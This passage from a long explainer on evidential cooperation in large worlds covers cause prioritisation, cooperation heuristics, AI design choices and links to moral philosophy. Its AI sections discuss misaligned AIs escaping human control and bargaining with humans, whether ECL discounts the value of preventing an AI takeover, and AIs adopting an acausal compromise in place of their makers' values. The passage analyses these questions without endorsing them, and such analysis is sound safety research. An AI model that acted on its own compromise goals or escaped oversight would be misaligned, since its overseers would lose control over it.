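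Oesterheld concludes that people who try to change moral attitudes should promote care and fairness over loyalty, authority and sanctity. An alien who values loyalty wants loyalty to her own leaders, so more loyalty on Earth does nothing for her. He also wants people to favour their own nation or species less and to judge charities more by their results. However, someone with only private concerns would lose by this, and people disagree even about what is fair, since a progressive may think inequality unfair and a libertarian may think redistribution unfair. The conclusion also matches the politics of most people interested in these ideas, which is a reason to check it carefully.

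Moral pluralism follows because the compromise contains many values, whereas people who think hard about ethics often settle on one theory. Oesterheld is mainly a utilitarian, but he thinks it would be better from ECL's standpoint if people like him also cared about other things. He can't say which things, or how much they should care about them.

His case for moral reflection starts from his own uncertainty about whether insect suffering matters. He would benefit if more people thought about it. Distant agents with their own open moral questions presumably want others to act on the answers those agents would reach after reflection. But many people favour moral debate because they expect their side to win, and they can't all be right. Debate can also push people further apart, and nobody knows whether it would bring human values closer to the compromise.

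### Making peace between other people

ECL can also give someone a stake in a quarrel that has nothing to do with her. Oesterheld takes an ordinary prisoner's dilemma between two players whose value systems are equally common in the universe, and supposes that no other value system has an interest in the result. A third party who accepts ECL should then value each outcome at the sum of the two payoffs:

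| | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets | Value to the third party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Only player 1 cooperates | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Only player 2 cooperates | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Both defect | 1 | 1 | 2 |

An outsider who cares about neither side would value all four outcomes at zero without ECL, but with it she values each act of cooperation at 1 unit, whatever the other player does. This gives her a reason to persuade either player to cooperate, even if both would think ECL absurd.

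Now suppose player 1 accepts ECL and player 2 has never heard of it. The last column then gives her effective payoffs, while his stay the same. Cooperating is better for her by 1 unit whatever he does, so in a single round she should cooperate even if she expects him to defect.

Most quarrels on Earth last more than one round. If she always cooperated, he would do best by always defecting, and the total would be 3 in every round when it could be 4. She may therefore do better to punish him by defecting. A round in which both defect lowers the total by 1 compared with her cooperating alone, and each later round in which both cooperate raises it by 1, so one round of punishment that leads to two rounds of cooperation increases the total overall. Oesterheld says the best strategy for repeated games of this kind needs more research.

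Peacemaking can do harm if only one side cooperates. If a lone cooperator got −2 instead of 0, the players' total payoff would be 1, less than the 2 from mutual defection. The third party should then persuade one player only if there is more than a one in three chance that the other will cooperate too.

The peace might also hurt some other value system. In Oesterheld's example, the survivors of a nuclear war might build a more callous society, so distant agents who approve of such societies would lose if the nuclear powers avoided war. He doesn't find this persuasive, because it rests on a chain of unlikely assumptions.

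### Research and persuasion first

Research on ECL could help cooperators whatever they turn out to want, and so could persuading other people to take part. Oesterheld points out that if someone who accepts ECL convinces two others, she achieves twice as much through them as she could by cooperating alone, and they may convince others in turn. He thinks small groups should plausibly concentrate on this before trying to promote the values of distant agents directly. *Acausal safety*, the Manifund funding proposal described in the first section, similarly focuses on research and AI.

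However, the supply of people willing to think about such a speculative idea will run out, and converts are useful only if they eventually do something besides converting others. Research is safer here because it might reveal a mistake in the argument, whereas promoting the argument would spread the mistake. But research also carries the risk, discussed earlier, that people will learn too much about their bargaining position before they commit themselves.

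### Gloor's rules of thumb

Nobody can calculate the full compromise for each decision. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, Gloor therefore looks for "cooperation heuristics", simple rules that would give roughly the same results if everyone followed them. The most modest is to help other cooperators' values when one can do them a lot of good cheaply, and not to harm them for a small gain. His more ambitious procedure runs roughly as follows:

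1. Consider only value systems that people on Earth hold. Weight them by how many of their supporters take ECL seriously and how much influence those supporters have, then correct for accidents of history.
2. Find out what would help each value system, for instance by asking its supporters. Use a random draw to decide which unfamiliar ones to study.
3. Change the resulting projects so that they do less harm and more good to other value systems, and give extra weight to any that lose out in the process.
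4. Work mainly on whatever one is best placed to do, compared with other people who take ECL seriously.
5. Set aside some time, perhaps an hour a month, to look for cheap ways to help a value system chosen at random.

Limiting the list to values found on Earth is less of a loss than it might seem. A compromise with more members gives each a smaller share of everyone's attention, so adding obscure value systems does not help much. People also know best how to help those they can talk to.

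Gloor worries most about "superrationalizing", in which someone thinks she is following one rule while actually following another. He invents two groups, the Straightforwardists, whose priorities most other value systems share, and the Complicatedists, whose priorities hardly anyone shares. The Straightforwardists decide to do whatever obviously helps many value systems, without much further thought. This rule appeals to them because it suits them, but the Complicatedists have no such reason to adopt it, so the Straightforwardists can't count on them to do so.

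The Complicatedists can make the opposite mistake. If they all join popular projects and never look for unusual ones, they should not expect anyone else to look for the unusual projects that would help them.

Gloor concludes that projects that serve both one's own values and other people's are less risky than pure favours but produce smaller gains. He wrote the procedure as an exercise and was not convinced that people should follow it.

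### A donor's choice

A numerical example shows why shared projects are safer. A donor who wants to reduce suffering can support her own cause, pay for something that people who want a flourishing future would value enormously, or support a project that does some of each. *Implications of ECL* tentatively suggests that our decisions are at least 10% as much evidence about people with different values as about people who share ours, so we should care at least 10% as much about their values. Suppose she uses 10%, her units of value are comparable with those of people who want a flourishing future, and distant donors with the opposite priorities face the same choice with the causes reversed.

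| | Units for her values | Units for theirs | Total at 10% weight | Total if her help has a 50% chance of being worthless to them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her own cause | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| The favour | 0 | 1,500 | 150 | 75 |
| The shared project | 80 | 600 | 140 | 110 |

If she knows what the others want, she should do them the favour. If she is only half sure, the shared project becomes the best of her three options and the favour becomes the worst. At a weight of 1%, she should support her own cause even if she is sure what the others want.

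### How much more should distant civilisations matter?

Some work would benefit distant civilisations in general, for example by making future AI systems more willing to cooperate with them. Finnveden's *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations* estimates how much more we should value such work if we accept ECL.

Even without ECL, we would care somewhat about benefits to a random civilisation, because its values partly overlap with ours. Let *f* be the value to us of giving it 1 unit, if 1 unit for our own values is worth 1. We would then rather help it by 1 unit than help ourselves by *x* units if *f* is greater than *x*. With ECL, we also have to consider what the civilisations linked to us will do:

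1. If they each help a random civilisation by 1 unit, each act is worth *f* to us.
2. If they each help their own values by *x* units, we benefit only as far as their values overlap with ours.
3. Let *r* again be the strength of our link with those who don't share our values, relative to those who do. The part of our total influence that falls on our own values is then *f* / [*f* + *r*(1 − *f*)], and each act in step 2 is worth *x* times this fraction.
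4. The two options are equally good when *x* = *f* + *r*(1 − *f*).

ECL therefore raises the value of a benefit to a random civilisation from *f* to *f* + *r*(1 − *f*). Finnveden thinks there is a one in three chance that our values are fairly simple, in which case a third of evolved civilisations might share them. Otherwise, benefits to others might be worth 10% as much to us as benefits to ourselves. This makes *f* about 18%. If we guess that *r* is 1/3, the value rises to about 45%, or 2.5 times as much.

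Finnveden calls these numbers "terrible" and expects further thought to lead to a multiplier between 1.5 and 10. The model also assumes that other civilisations face a comparable choice, which Finnveden considers a bit shaky. If *r* is 1/10 instead of 1/3, the multiplier falls to about 1.5, and if *r* is 1/100, ECL makes hardly any difference. ECL makes the most difference to people who care little about aliens for their own sake. For someone who would otherwise value benefits to aliens at only 1%, an *r* of 1/3 would raise that to 34%.

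### Could acting on it backfire?

In the donor's table, a wrong guess does no good, but it could also do harm. Suppose there is a 60% chance that her favour does the others 1,500 units of good and a 40% chance that it does them 1,500 units of harm. The expected benefit is 300 units, which at a weight of 10% is worth 30 to her, compared with 100 for her own cause.

In *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, Buhler argues that people should assume ECL makes no practical difference and abandon this "no-big-deal prior" only for good evidence. He reasons that there are many more ways to serve values that nobody relevant holds than to serve values they do hold, so someone who tries is more likely to end up a "sucker" than to gain. He quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who strongly suspects that anyone who acts on such reasoning today will later seem badly mistaken, even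 if the theory is correct.

Gloor replies that honest mistakes should be as likely to give a value system too much weight as too little. This would prevent a systematic bias against anyone, but it would not make the help effective. Asking people on Earth what they want is a better answer, because they can at least tell us whether a project would help or harm their values. We would still have to guess how many distant cooperators share those values. The objection is therefore strong against large sacrifices for imagined aliens, but much weaker against small sacrifices for value systems whose supporters we can ask.

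Critics can also call the advice too vague. Gloor admits that many of his steps rely on intuition, which leaves much room for bias. Someone who accepts ECL only in part can pick the steps that favour what she already wanted to do. For example, *Implications of ECL* considers the possibility that ten times as many agents share our dislike of suffering as share our idea of a good future. If our link with the first group were on average half as strong as our link with the second, work against suffering would become five times as valuable. Someone already working to reduce suffering will welcome this result, but nobody has measured either number, and Finnveden has thought less about this implication than about the others.

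Oesterheld suggests testing a decision by asking whether cooperators with other values would plausibly reach the same one. A suffering reducer should be suspicious if she keeps concluding from ECL that she should reduce suffering. The test can expose some excuses, but it can't show that a decision is right.

### Which advice changes a decision?

People already have ordinary reasons to do much of this. Gloor says that his most modest rule would suit those who reject ECL but want easy ways to cooperate with others. There are also good reasons to favour peace and open moral debate without considering distant aliens. When Torges (2022) appealed for funds for the Center on Long-Term Risk, he listed ECL as one of its three research programmes, alongside work on conflict between AI systems. He said ECL made much of the group's work on AI cooperation more valuable, though the group already had other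 reasons to do that work.

An additional reason changes a decision only if the choice was fairly close. With Finnveden's multiplier of 2.5, work that benefits distant civilisations becomes more valuable than the alternative if it was already more than 40% as valuable. The threshold is two thirds with a multiplier of 1.5, and a tenth with a multiplier of 10.

ECL probably doesn't change the case for preventing human extinction enough to matter. If humanity died out from a cause other than AI, aliens might eventually settle some of the space we would have used, and ECL gives us a reason to count that as partly making up for the loss. But according to *Implications of ECL*, ECL is unlikely to make a random alien civilisation's values count for more than half as much as our own. If so, at least half the value of preventing extinction would remain even if aliens were certain to take all of the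 space.

ECL makes more of a difference when nothing else supports the choice. It could lead someone to give up a campaign she expects to win, or to make a real sacrifice for values whose supporters can never repay her. It is also the only reason to spend money on spreading ECL. The first two choices depend on a fairly strong correlation between the decisions of agents with different values, and the third is hardly worth the money without one. Someone who thinks this correlation is close to zero can ignore all three, but she still has other reasons to make peace between her neighbours.

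## What would it change in the design of advanced AI?

Most people who take ECL seriously think it matters more for how AI systems are designed than for where donors send their money. *Implications of ECL* gives two reasons. Later decision-makers should know much more about which values exist elsewhere. They will also decide what to do with large parts of the universe, whereas a donor today can do little that would matter to a distant agent who values, say, art. If advanced AI systems make those later decisions, how they reason about distant agents could matter more than any help we give such agents ourselves.

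Other civilisations will probably build advanced AI too. Oesterheld argues in *Values and non-causal reasoning of superintelligent AIs* that evolved minds are hard to maintain and improve, even as software. Many of the potential participants in a compromise may therefore be AIs, and their makers will have determined, deliberately or not, whether they take part. Nguyen and Aldred think the main practical lesson of ECL is to build AI that cooperates with agents with other values, whether or not it ends up with the values its makers intended.

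### Three designs

A developer could give an AI only human values, or could make the compromise its goal. A third option is to give the AI human values and try to ensure that it would find and adopt the compromise itself if the argument for ECL is sound.

The first design helps distant cooperators only as far as they share human values. Oesterheld imagines a civilisation of billions of happy, law-abiding, artistic aliens who look ugly to us and enslave or kill trillions of less intelligent creatures every year. He suspects that many people who care about distant aliens would also care about the victims, and so would think much less of this civilisation. Distant cooperators might judge us the same way if our AI continued our present treatment of animals. Developers might also give the AI the values people apply to their own lives, which may differ from what people want for distant societies.

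A variant of this design aims only to prevent the worst outcomes. Some people want a universe full of intense pleasure and others want a variety of human societies, but nearly everyone wants to avoid war, suffering and early death. Making AI failures less terrible would therefore serve many value systems. In 2017, Oesterheld thought this was worth investigating but unlikely to be a top priority, partly because researchers had found it hard to do concrete work on it.

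In the second design, the AI could look for cooperators in its own model of the world, work out their goals and combine them, much as it might do with the goals of humans, so nobody would have to list what aliens want. Oesterheld tentatively suggests that this may even be easier to specify than a goal based on human values, because "agents who cooperate on these grounds" may have a shorter description than "humans". But he doubts that most people would agree to such a goal. Also, if ECL is wrong, the AI would go on serving alien values and we would get nothing in return.

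The third design protects against this kind of mistake. If we have chosen the wrong weights for the compromise, the AI can find better ones, and if it discovers that there are no other agents, it can stop spending resources on them. DiGiovanni doubts that ECL can guide early AIs, and probably superintelligences too. If he is right, an AI with the third design could work this out and pursue human values.

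We can compare the designs using invented figures. Suppose an AI that serves only human values is worth 100 units to us. If ECL is sound, an AI that joins the compromise is worth 300, including the help we should then expect from elsewhere. If ECL is unsound, an AI with the compromise built in is worth 20. Suppose also that an AI left to decide for itself has a 50% chance of recognising the argument if it is sound, and never accepts it if it is unsound.

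| Design | Value to us if ECL is sound | Value to us if ECL is unsound |
|---|---|---|
| Human values only | 100 | 100 |
| Compromise built in | 300 | 20 |
| AI decides for itself | 200 | 100 |

Building in the compromise is better than using human values alone if ECL has more than about a 29% chance of being sound, and better than the third design if that chance is more than about 44%. On these figures the third design is never worse than the first, but only because they assume the AI never accepts ECL when it is unsound. If the AI had a 25% chance of making that mistake, the last figure in the table would fall to 80, and the third design would be better than the first only if ECL had more than about a 17% chance of being sound.

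The third design also depends on the decision theory the AI starts with. That theory may result from choices about the AI's architecture, without anyone programming it explicitly. Oesterheld therefore wants researchers to find out which design choices lead to which decision theories, and thinks this could be among the most effective work altruists have considered. An AI could also fail to cooperate because it doesn't believe in universes it cannot observe, doesn't care about them, or never thinks of this kind of cooperation, but he expects these causes to be harder to influence.

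An AI that starts out following causal decision theory (CDT) would probably not correct itself. CDT can give it a reason to commit to cooperating with copies made later, but not with AIs that arose independently in other civilisations. Developers who let the AI decide whether to cooperate therefore still partly determine the answer by how they teach it to make decisions.

### Do an AI's original values still matter?

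If every AI adopts the same compromise, their original goals may seem unimportant. An AI that started with the goal of making paperclips would end up with the same goal as one that started with the goal of reducing suffering.

Oesterheld replies that the AIs' original values determine what the compromise is. Suppose *m* equally powerful civilisations each build one AI, and the compromise gives all their values equal weight. A civilisation that successfully gives its AI the right values then determines 1/*m* of the goal of each of the *m* AIs, which is the same total influence as determining the whole goal of one AI without a compromise.

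Gains from trade can make it even more important to give an AI the right values. Suppose there are 100 civilisations with different values, and the utility an AI produces for a value system is the square root of the share of its resources it spends on that system. Without a compromise, a civilisation whose AI shares its values gets 1 unit. With a compromise, each of the 100 AIs spends 1% of its resources on those values and produces 0.1 units, so the civilisation gets 10. If its AI had wanted paperclips instead, the compromise would have included paperclips in place of the civilisation's values, and the civilisation would have got nothing. Giving its AI the wrong values therefore loses the civilisation 10 units with a compromise, compared with 1 without.

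The loss is smaller if many other civilisations share its values. If 50 of the 100 do, and each value system gets resources in proportion to the number of AIs that hold it, one failure reduces their total from about 70.7 units to 70. Without a compromise, they would have lost a full unit. So original values still matter after a compromise, but they can matter less than they would without one, contrary to Oesterheld's claim.

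Oesterheld is also unsure whether some version of the opposite argument might work. Even if all the AIs wanted paperclips, they might give their makers' values some weight because their makers once held all the power. An updateless AI might do this if it set aside its knowledge of who ended up in control. Oesterheld considers this an intuition, not yet an argument, and doesn't think it should affect anyone's priorities.

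### Fallback values

An AI that ends up with the wrong values may still trade with other civilisations. In 2014, Nick Bostrom suggested giving AIs "porous" values, which other agents can satisfy using few resources. Oesterheld recommends them as a backup in case the attempt to give an AI human values fails.

Suppose a failed AI wants copies of a pattern. A distant civilisation can make one copy with 1 unit of resources, and the AI would give up 100 units of its own to have it exist. If each does what the other wants, the civilisation uses 1 unit and gets 100 units' worth of work on its own goals. If the AI wanted something that took the civilisation 100 units to make, they would gain nothing by trading.

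Most of this benefit goes to other civilisations. We benefit too, because if we choose such a fallback, that is evidence that civilisations elsewhere do the same. Some of their failed AIs will then be willing to do a lot for our values while giving up little. This reason is only as strong as the correlation between our decisions and theirs, but we also give up little by choosing a fallback, since it matters only if the original plan has failed.

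A less exotic approach is to avoid giving AIs traits that would make them treat others badly. Finnveden mentions spite and values that rule out compromise, and suggests preventing AIs from making bad decisions early on. Forethought's *Project Ideas* points out that humans could benefit too. There might be a period when misaligned AIs, whose values are very different from those their makers intended, have escaped human control but cannot yet be sure of winning a conflict. A settlement could then benefit both sides, and an AI that wanted revenge would be less likely to accept one. Some aliens that an AI might meet or trade with probably also have values that overlap with ours. There is therefore a case for avoiding spite even if ECL is wrong, which is not true of most proposals in this area.

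### Should we help misaligned AIs elsewhere?

Some distant civilisations may already have lost control to misaligned AIs. These AIs could have vast resources, and some might find ECL persuasive. We might therefore have a reason to help their values, as evidence that they help ours. CLR lists three pieces by Finnveden on this subject, all from 2023: *ECL with AI*, *Can we benefit the values of distant AIs?* and *Are our choices analogous to AIs' choices?*

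ECL might give us reason to worry slightly less about AI taking over here, since the AI would at least be pursuing goals that some distant AIs approve of. *Implications of ECL* describes this effect as minor and unlikely to halve the value of preventing a takeover. Suppose ECL implied that we should care 20% as much about such an AI's values as about our own, and there was a 30% chance that the AI was the kind of agent that takes part in ECL. Preventing a takeover would then still be worth 94% of what we thought before. Finnveden would be surprised if we should care more than 50% as much about such an AI's values as about our own. Many misaligned AIs may also have no interest in ECL or in what happens elsewhere.

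We could also change how we build AI so that, if it turns out misaligned, it is more likely to succeed at something distant AIs would value. For example, we might make it more competent by their standards. Finnveden finds it very difficult to tell whether a given change of this kind would do good or harm. Any of them would also be much worse for us than building an AI that shares our values or accepts our corrections.

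All of this assumes that our decisions are linked to those of misaligned AIs. The argument for a link is the same as for aliens with different values, since the question of whether to cooperate can be posed without reference to anyone's particular goals. But AIs probably have minds less like ours than evolved aliens do, and they face different decisions. Most of our evidence about who accepts this kind of argument also comes from people like us, so when one of us accepts it, we may learn a lot about other humans but very little about AIs. Finnveden therefore thinks the case for cooperating with misaligned AIs is weaker than the case for cooperating with evolved civilisations that have not yet built advanced AI, but says that further thought might change this conclusion.

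An AI and its makers are in very different positions. The makers act first, know little about the values of distant agents and can influence what the AI will want. The AI acts later, knows more and may control far more resources. It will never have to decide what goals to give its makers, so it is unclear which of its choices would correspond to theirs. Perhaps the closest is deciding whether to spare them. If the AI already knows what its own makers did, its choice is no evidence about them, but it may still be evidence about makers elsewhere.

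Under Finnveden's condition for a mutually beneficial deal, these differences can greatly raise how much each side must gain relative to what it gives up. Suppose a builder's choice is a twentieth as much evidence about AIs as about other builders, and an AI's choice is a hundredth as much evidence about builders as about other AIs. Both sides can then benefit only if their ratios of gains to losses multiply to more than 20 × 100 = 2,000.

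That is possible, because an AI could help us while giving up very little. *Implications of ECL* gives the example of an AI that leaves humanity a utopia the size of a solar system instead of killing everyone. A galaxy like ours has at least a hundred billion stars, so the AI would be giving up a tiny fraction of what it could control. If builders could do anything useful for distant AIs, the product could easily exceed 2,000. But nobody knows how they could, and if their efforts are worth nothing to the AIs, there is no deal, however little an AI would give up by sparing us. An AI would also have this reason to spare us only if some distant agents would rather see a civilisation like ours preserved than have the same resources used for something else.

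Cooperating with misaligned AIs would make little difference to how much we should value work that benefits distant civilisations in general. Finnveden estimates that ECL with evolved aliens makes such work 1.5 to 10 times as valuable, and expects that including AIs would at most double its value again. Civilisations run by misaligned AIs are probably not much more numerous than other civilisations, and we have less reason to cooperate with them.

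### Is it urgent?

Nguyen and Aldred argue for working on evidential cooperation before anyone builds advanced AI, because the AI's makers will influence how it treats other value systems and may not get a second chance. Wei Dai, who helped develop updateless decision theory, asked what useful work anyone could do on it while decision theory is unsettled. Trying to build a decision theory into an AI before we know which one is right could make things worse, and a wise civilisation could work on the problem later.

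Finnveden largely agrees with leaving such questions to the future. *Implications of ECL* looks only for mistakes we might be unable to undo, such as AIs making rash commitments or learning too much too early. It suggests we might prevent early AI systems from thinking about these subjects until both they and we are more competent.

A partial answer to Dai's question is that developers can avoid giving AI systems spiteful values and try not to fix their decision theory permanently, without knowing which theory is correct. But waiting is not neutral if ordinary training already gives AI systems habits of reasoning about similar agents. Somebody has to check what those habits are, which is difficult without getting the systems to think about the questions that Finnveden might want to keep from them.

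It is also unclear how dangerous such thinking would be. In their FAQ on LessWrong, Nguyen and Aldred say that a race to make commitments doesn't seem to make much sense within ECL alone. The danger comes mainly from AIs that also predict and respond to one another, as in acausal trade. Finnveden adds that ECL might even discourage early commitments, because using them to get ahead of everyone else is uncooperative. Treutlein, however, cites Xu and Hubinger (2021) for the concern that promoting this kind of reasoning could make other risks from AI worse.

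Current models can already follow much of the reasoning, so keeping early AI systems away from these ideas may no longer be realistic. Claude Fable 5 did very well on questions about copies of itself in 2026 work by Cooper, Oesterheld and their colleagues, though smaller models in another 2026 study contradicted themselves. Neither result shows what a model would do with real resources at stake, or whether it would help agents it could never observe and whose goals differ from its own. We also don't know whether a model's views on such questions would survive further training or carry over to its successors.

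## Can it serve as a foundation for impartial morality?

If agents with very different goals accepted ECL, and their decisions were linked closely enough, they would all behave much as an impartial moralist would. They would help agents who can never repay them, make the same effort whether or not anyone was watching, and stop favouring their own values over those of other cooperators. If they were updateless, they would go on helping even after learning that it set back their own goals. Perhaps every rational agent therefore has a reason to be moral, whatever her goals are.

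### Drescher's version

Drescher (2006), in *Good and Real*, defends a claim like this in a chapter called "Deriving Ought from Is". He calls the idea subjunctive reciprocity, because it concerns what others would do if we acted in a certain way. According to the *Transcript* of a talk he gave in 2009, his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Choosing is a kind of computation. An agent works out what would be the case if she took each action, then takes the one with the best result. She can do this in a fully deterministic universe, just as a computer really adds up a list of numbers even though the total was never in doubt.
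2. What would be the case if she acted includes more than what her act causes. In a deterministic universe, the state of the world a billion years ago either led to Drescher's raising his right hand now or didn't. He can't change that state. But if he wanted it to have been the kind that led to a raised hand, he would only have to raise his hand.
3. Newcomb's problem works the same way. If a player takes only the closed box, the past was such that the predictor foresaw this and put $1,000,000 in it.
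4. She can have this kind of reason even when she already knows the result. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the predictor filled the large one only if he foresaw that she would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing the million. Drescher thinks she should leave it, even with the million in front of her.
5. Two players who both solve a prisoner's dilemma correctly will give the same answer, as they would to a sum. In his version they get $99 each by cooperating and $1 each by defecting, so they should cooperate.
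6. The person she helps need not be the person who helps her. Her decision to help one person can match someone else's decision to help her, even if she already knows that he has done so.

Drescher concludes that we should treat others as we would like others to treat us in similar situations. This is close to the Golden Rule, although the agent still follows it to further its own goals.

A 2009 review of the book, also titled *Good and Real*, accepts this conclusion but not step 2. The reviewer can't see why Drescher's relation between an act and the past should count for more than a correlation unless it is a form of causation. Drescher admits he has no full theory of the relation. Steps 4 and 6 also require something like the updateless standpoint, which many evidential decision theorists reject.

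Step 5 assumes that both players are perfectly rational and know this about each other. Drescher knew of no satisfactory way to extend the argument to people with more limited rationality. ECL offers one, because even a weak link between decisions can be enough if there are many agents. But ECL doesn't work for the egoist, whom Drescher most needs to persuade. Someone who cares only about her own comfort gains nothing from what happens beyond our horizon. Her neighbours could make her more comfortable, but Oesterheld argues that links between decisions rarely matter on Earth. So ECL can give a reason only to agents whose goals concern the wider world.

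Drescher also thinks that people already sense these links and that their moral intuitions come partly from this. The forum post *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?* develops the idea with a story about a man dying in a desert. A perfect predictor will rescue him only if it foresees that he will pay one cent afterwards. Anyone who would refuse to pay dies, so all the survivors are people who pay. The post suggests that natural selection favoured parental care in a similar way, and that a selfish parent with the right decision theory would act like a loving one.

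One commenter finds it simpler to suppose that evolution made people love their children and dislike breaking promises. Oesterheld's evidence supports this explanation. Most people don't seem to reason superrationally, and evolution can produce cooperation more directly, for instance by making animals kind to close relatives.

### Kant's universal law

Immanuel Kant held that we should act only on principles we could want everyone to follow, which rules out false promises. In his example, a man considers borrowing money on a promise he knows he won't keep. If everyone in need did this, nobody would believe such promises, so he can't want everyone to follow his principle.

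Someone applying Kant's test asks what would happen if everyone acted in a certain way. An evidential decision theorist asks how many more people she should expect to act that way if she does, which can lead to a different choice. Suppose the decision correlation in the donation game is 0.1, just below the threshold for cooperating. A player who asks only which choice she would want everyone to make will cooperate, but an evidential decision theorist will defect. Martin Gardner, one of the friends in Hofstadter's contest, felt this conflict. He defected, saying that he would cooperate "by the Kantian imperative" if he wanted to maximise his satisfaction, but defect if he wanted to maximise his money.

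Kant's principle and ECL both face the problem of how to describe an act. Oesterheld also notes that some philosophers, including Derek Parfit, have read Kant's principle as partly a rule of thumb for getting good consequences, which would bring it closer to ECL. But Kant thought moral requirements bind us whatever we want, while ECL offers only what he called hypothetical imperatives, which are advice that depends on a person's goals.

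### Choosing without knowing one's place

John Harsanyi and John Rawls both tested moral principles by asking what people would choose if they didn't know who they were going to be. Harsanyi's chooser has an equal chance of being anyone, so she picks whatever gives people the highest average utility. Rawls's choosers don't know their social position, their talents or their idea of a good life. He argued they would accept inequalities only if these benefited the worst off.

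A common objection to veil-of-ignorance arguments is that it is unclear why a rich woman who knows she is rich should care what she would have chosen in ignorance. Rawls could answer that ignorance makes the choice fair, but this persuades only people who already want to be fair. ECL adds another answer, which is that if she helps the values of the poor, that is evidence that rich agents elsewhere with other values will help hers. Oesterheld also says that updatelessness makes Harsanyi's argument more appealing, since an updateless agent decides from a similar standpoint.

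ECL only partly resembles the veil-of-ignorance arguments of Rawls and Harsanyi. ECL's cooperators have to know what they want, which Rawls's choosers don't know about themselves. Harsanyi's chooser might turn out to be someone who has never thought about decision theory. An agent who accepts ECL knows that she isn't such a person, so she can't have the chooser's reason for protecting such people, which is that she might be one of them.

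### Gauthier's bargain

David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) is closer to ECL in spirit, because it also tries to derive morality from what is rational for each person. Gauthier argues that a rational person will become a "constrained maximiser", who cooperates with people she expects to cooperate and defects against everyone else. This requires that people can read each other's intentions fairly well.

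Suppose two players get $2 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets $3 and a lone cooperator nothing. Half of the population are constrained maximisers, and the rest always defect. Let *p* be the chance that two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate, and *q* the chance that one of them mistakes a defector for a cooperator and loses out. On average:

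- a constrained maximiser gets 1 + *p*/2 − *q*/2;
- someone who always defects gets 1 + *q*.

Being a constrained maximiser is better if *p* is more than three times *q*. In ECL, nobody can recognise anyone, so the correlation between decisions has to replace recognition. With these payoffs and a single partner, a player should cooperate if that correlation is above 0.5.

Gauthier's theory gives people a reason to cooperate only with those who can benefit them, so it doesn't directly protect anyone who has nothing to contribute. On Oesterheld's account, ECL does better because it gives us a reason to help cooperators who could never help us.

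### Who is left out?

ECL still excludes everyone who doesn't reason in this way. Oesterheld imagines Alice, a causal decision theorist who would defect even against a copy of herself. If morality rested on ECL alone, we would have no moral reason to care about her suffering, or about that of young children and most, if not all, animals. Nearly everyone would find this absurd.

Defenders can reply that many cooperators care about Alice, children and animals, so the compromise will protect them. Cohen (2008) similarly argues in *Contractarianism and Interspecies Welfare Conflicts* that, in theories like Gauthier's, the parties to a moral agreement could accept norms that recognise the moral standing of some animals.

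The protection is real but depends on what the cooperators happen to want. Suppose 1,000 equally weighted cooperators could spare an animal great pain by giving up 10 units of value in total. If 50 of them each value sparing it at 1 unit, the group should spare it. If only 5 do, the group should let it suffer, although its pain is the same in both cases.

Another reply is that if we harm weaker beings, we should expect stronger ones to harm us. But cooperators have nothing to fear from a rule that excludes only those who don't reason about cooperation at all. The boundary is not sharp, though, and a far more intelligent agent might think human reasoning is too crude to count. A cooperator who worries about this has a reason to set a low standard herself. That might protect Alice, who can at least follow the argument, but it would not protect a newborn baby or a fish.

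### Should a billionaire count for more?

The compromise usually gives more weight to people with more resources, whereas an impartial moralist would give everyone's interests equal weight.

The best reply is that the compromise gives weight to value systems, not to individuals. If people who share the beggar's values are as rich on average as people who share the billionaire's, the two value systems can get equal weight, however unequal the two individuals are. This reply works for the beggar's views about what the world should be like, but not for his wish for a meal. Hardly anyone far away shares that wish, so it counts only to the extent that cooperators care about hungry people. The reply also fails if a value system has few powerful supporters anywhere.

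The updateless standpoint gives more support for impartial morality. Suppose one person will have 99 units of resources and another will have 1, and each person's utility is the square root of the resources devoted to their values. If they keep what they have, their utilities are about 9.95 and 1, or 5.5 on average. If they share equally, each gets a utility of about 7.1. Before they know who will be rich, both should prefer to share. But after the richer person learns her position, she will still share only if she is updateless or has enough evidence that sharing will benefit her values elsewhere.

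### Cooperating sadists

Oesterheld describes a donation game in which all twenty players are pure sadists, and the prizes are hours in which they may torture a slave. With the usual figures, moving from universal defection to universal cooperation raises each sadist's prize from 5 hours to 38, and the total from 100 hours of torture to 760. If their decisions are closely linked, they should cooperate by ECL's reasoning, but morally they should defect.

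Sadists are plausibly rare among cooperators, in which case a compromise across the whole universe would oppose torture. But their rarity doesn't give sadists a reason to accept such a compromise. If all they want is more torture, and everyone else wants less, no deal can benefit both sides. The sadists would do better to cooperate only with one another. ECL could restrain them only if they also wanted something else that other agents could provide.

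Oesterheld uses the example to answer a different objection, that agents with the right decision theory would all discover the same moral truths and so have no differences to trade over. He replies that a decision theory tells an agent how to achieve her goals, not which goals to have. Someone could build moral rules into a decision theory, but a sadist would then have no reason to adopt it.

### Does the motive matter?

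Oesterheld distinguishes helping others because of ECL from caring about them for their own sake. He borrows an example from Yudkowsky, in which one philosopher cares about other people but recommends selfishness because free markets benefit everyone. Another recommends altruism but appeals only to our own interests, arguing that kind people end up happier.

Defenders can answer that a foundation for morality should give reasons to people who don't already care about others, and that ECL's reasons are unusually robust. The classic worry about self-interested morality is that people will cheat when nobody can see them. In ECL, secrecy doesn't remove the reason to cooperate, because cheating in secret is still evidence that similar agents elsewhere will cheat too.

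This answers the worry about cheating but doesn't make the motive moral. Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges fair prices only because it is good for business. He would stop if honesty became unprofitable. Likewise, someone who helped others only because of ECL would stop if she became convinced that the universe was small.

### "Ought" and "is"

Oesterheld concludes that ECL derives new advice about how to act from an agent's existing values, rather than deriving "ought" from "is" as Drescher hoped to do. He compares this to an egoist in sixteenth-century Spain who behaves like a devout Catholic to avoid punishment. She has new rules to follow because of her circumstances, but nobody would say that she had discovered the basis of morality.

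A defender of Drescher could reply that this comparison understates the result. The egoist's rules depend on who governs Spain, whereas the ideal compromise would be the same for all cooperators, whatever they initially wanted, and any of them could be mistaken about what it requires. If "ought" only means what a rational agent would do after taking everything into account, facts about the universe and her own goals might be enough to determine what she ought to do.

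"Morality" can coherently be used to mean the compromise among cooperating agents, but morality then depends on which agents exist and how much power they have. If most of the cooperators were sadists, the compromise could favour cruelty. Most people who believe in objective moral truths think cruelty would still be wrong in that case.
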